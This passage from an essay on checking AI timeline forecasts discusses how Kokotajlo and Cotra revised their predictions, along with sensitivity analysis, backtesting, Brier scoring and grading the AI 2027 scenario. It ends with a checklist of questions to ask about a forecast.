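Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030 and his date for the Superhuman AI Researcher from 2030 to 2031. He wanted to be cautious, and he expected AI progress to slow as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, his intuition was that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly trusted the model instead. He also widened his distribution in both directions, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

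Evidence since then suggests that both men adjusted in the wrong direction, although neither milestone has arrived. Undiscovered errors can make a forecast too late as well as too early. The errors found in the AI 2027 model had mostly made its dates too early, which may be why the group expected the undiscovered errors to do the same.

An adjustment is easier to dispute if the forecaster writes it as another method in the mixture. In August, the model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident, so he lowered the chances to 60% and 80%. He would have got the same result by giving 20% of the weight to a sceptical method with a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. A critic can then ask whether that method is plausible and whether it deserves 20% of the weight.

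Kokotajlo also wrote in December that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next update to move that way, which it did. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should usually revise now. Someone at 50% who sees a 70% chance of soon moving to 60% must also see a 30% chance of falling to about 27%. Otherwise, the present 50% is too low. In November, Mowshowitz complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many forecasters reacting to METR's report were making changes they should have made months earlier.

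### Vary each input

The first check is to vary the inputs one at a time and see how much the forecast changes. A forecast that Ajeya Cotra made on 14 January 2026 shows what can happen if the forecaster doesn't do this in advance. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at around 40.

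The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra's rule of thumb of two doublings a year gave 20 hours, which she raised a little because progress might have sped up. In March she reran the calculation with other doubling times. She also noticed that she should have started from the model's release in November, and the last column of the table uses that start date.

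| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Starting from the release date |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days (2019–2025) | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| 118 days (since 2024) | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 3.5 months (2025 only) | 54 hours | 68 hours |

In January, Cotra took the 118-day doubling time seriously, yet it gives a result above her 80th percentile. If she had made this table first, she would probably have chosen a higher median and a much higher 80th percentile.

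Changing one input at a time can miss how inputs interact. In Kokotajlo's December model, switching to a plain exponential delayed the Automated Coder by five years, but by only one year if horizons also doubled every four months. Varying the two or three most influential inputs together is therefore worthwhile.

### Run the method on the past

Forecasters can also pretend it is an earlier year and see whether their method would have predicted what happened next. titotal found a programming error in the AI 2027 model this way.

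Cotra concluded that she should have relied on the previous year's trend instead of the trend since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives figures for a small test of that rule. Horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically and every 185 days in 2024. In 2025, up to August, they doubled about every 135 days. Both earlier rates underpredicted growth in 2025, but the 2024 rate was closer. The previous year's trend was also the better predictor in early 2026, when the estimated horizon more than doubled in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

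Two successes during an acceleration are weak evidence for the rule, which would do badly in the year after a burst of progress ended. A fair test also has to use only the data available at the time of the forecast. METR later raised its estimate for GPT-5 by more than half, which a forecaster in August 2025 couldn't have known.

### Score short-range predictions

Many forecasters also make predictions for the next year or two, which can be scored long before a forecast for 2035. Cotra's predictions for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on revenue. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion.

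Part of this miss may have come from the starting figure. The survey she answered put revenue at the end of 2024 at about $4.5 billion, but a friend of hers thought it was closer to $6.4 billion. If she had applied the same growth to the higher figure, she would have predicted about $24 billion.

Cotra's time-horizon prediction for 2026 looked wrong within two months. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and it completed 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than 8 hours, succeeding at least once in six attempts at each. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on 5 March, she guessed that horizons on such tasks would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated in 2026. Other forecasters had told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was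 about right.

METR may never be able to check the 24-hour prediction, because its tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long. Cotra allowed for this in January, when she described her 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately. Her prediction for the Epoch Capabilities Index was 169. The AI Futures Project put the index at 161 in August, so her prediction for it was still plausible.

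She also listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026, such as organising a child's birthday party, and five that it probably wouldn't, such as organising a wedding. She was about 80% confident in each. One way to grade such a list is the Brier score, the average of:

(probability − result)², where the result is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't

Lower scores are better. Getting eight out of ten right gives a score of 0.16, and getting six right gives 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. But if the ten results are independent, a forecaster whose true accuracy is 80% will get six or fewer right about one time in eight. A single year's list is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

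Larger comparisons of forecasts with results help with this. The Forecasting Research Institute questions panels of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. In 2026 it concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect whatever those leaders promised within 6 months to take 6 to 18 months.

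That is only one period of fast progress, which favours the forecasters who expected the most. A period ending in August 2025 would have looked different. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over 2 hours. He then underestimated progress in 2026. Forecasters who correct fully for last year's error may make the opposite error this year.

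### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario is unusually easy to grade because it describes events month by month. In August 2026, its creators estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. A pace converts into a date as follows:

months from publication = months in the scenario / pace

The group calculated that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. The mid-2027 date implies that the scenario itself reaches the Automated Coder about 20 months after its publication in April 2025. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier because of this check.

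The overall pace is an average of measures that differ widely. Uplift had grown much more slowly than the scenario predicted, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of what uplift was in early 2025. A reader commenting on an earlier grading by the AI Futures Project had expected uplift to move with time horizons and was surprised that it scored so badly. The least accurate prediction was for public interest in AI, which has almost no effect on how fast AI improves. The group acknowledged that perhaps it should have left that measure out, which would have raised the overall pace. Such decisions are hard to make impartially once the results are known, so forecasters should choose the measures and the averaging method when they publish the forecast.

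*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described this as only about a month behind. But the end of August was only five months after the scenario's publication, so getting there in six months is 83% of the predicted pace, well within the group's later range. The review also notes that these were the easiest predictions to check.

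The scenario can be right about events but wrong about their timing, or the reverse. Its account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. Its account of mid-2026 was mostly wrong, since there was no sign that China had merged its AI projects. By November, the group thought AI was speeding up AI development five months ahead of the scenario, although in August it had judged overall progress to be behind.

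Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 was harder to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but notes that a more precise one, with predictions for the years before, would have been more useful. Without those earlier predictions, outsiders had to work out what progress should look like if the company was right.

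### Questions to ask about a forecast

- What exactly has to happen for the milestone to count, and does the forecast assume that nobody slows AI down?
- Which two inputs move the date most, and where did their values come from?
- If several methods agree, how many of them rely on the same tests, the same company or the same person's guesses?
- How did the forecaster choose the weights, and what date do a sceptic's weights give?
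- How far did the forecaster move the model's date by hand, and why in that direction?
- Would the method have predicted the past two years using only the data available at the time?
- What does it predict for the next 12 months, and will anyone still be able to measure the result?
- Which result would make the forecaster choose a later date?
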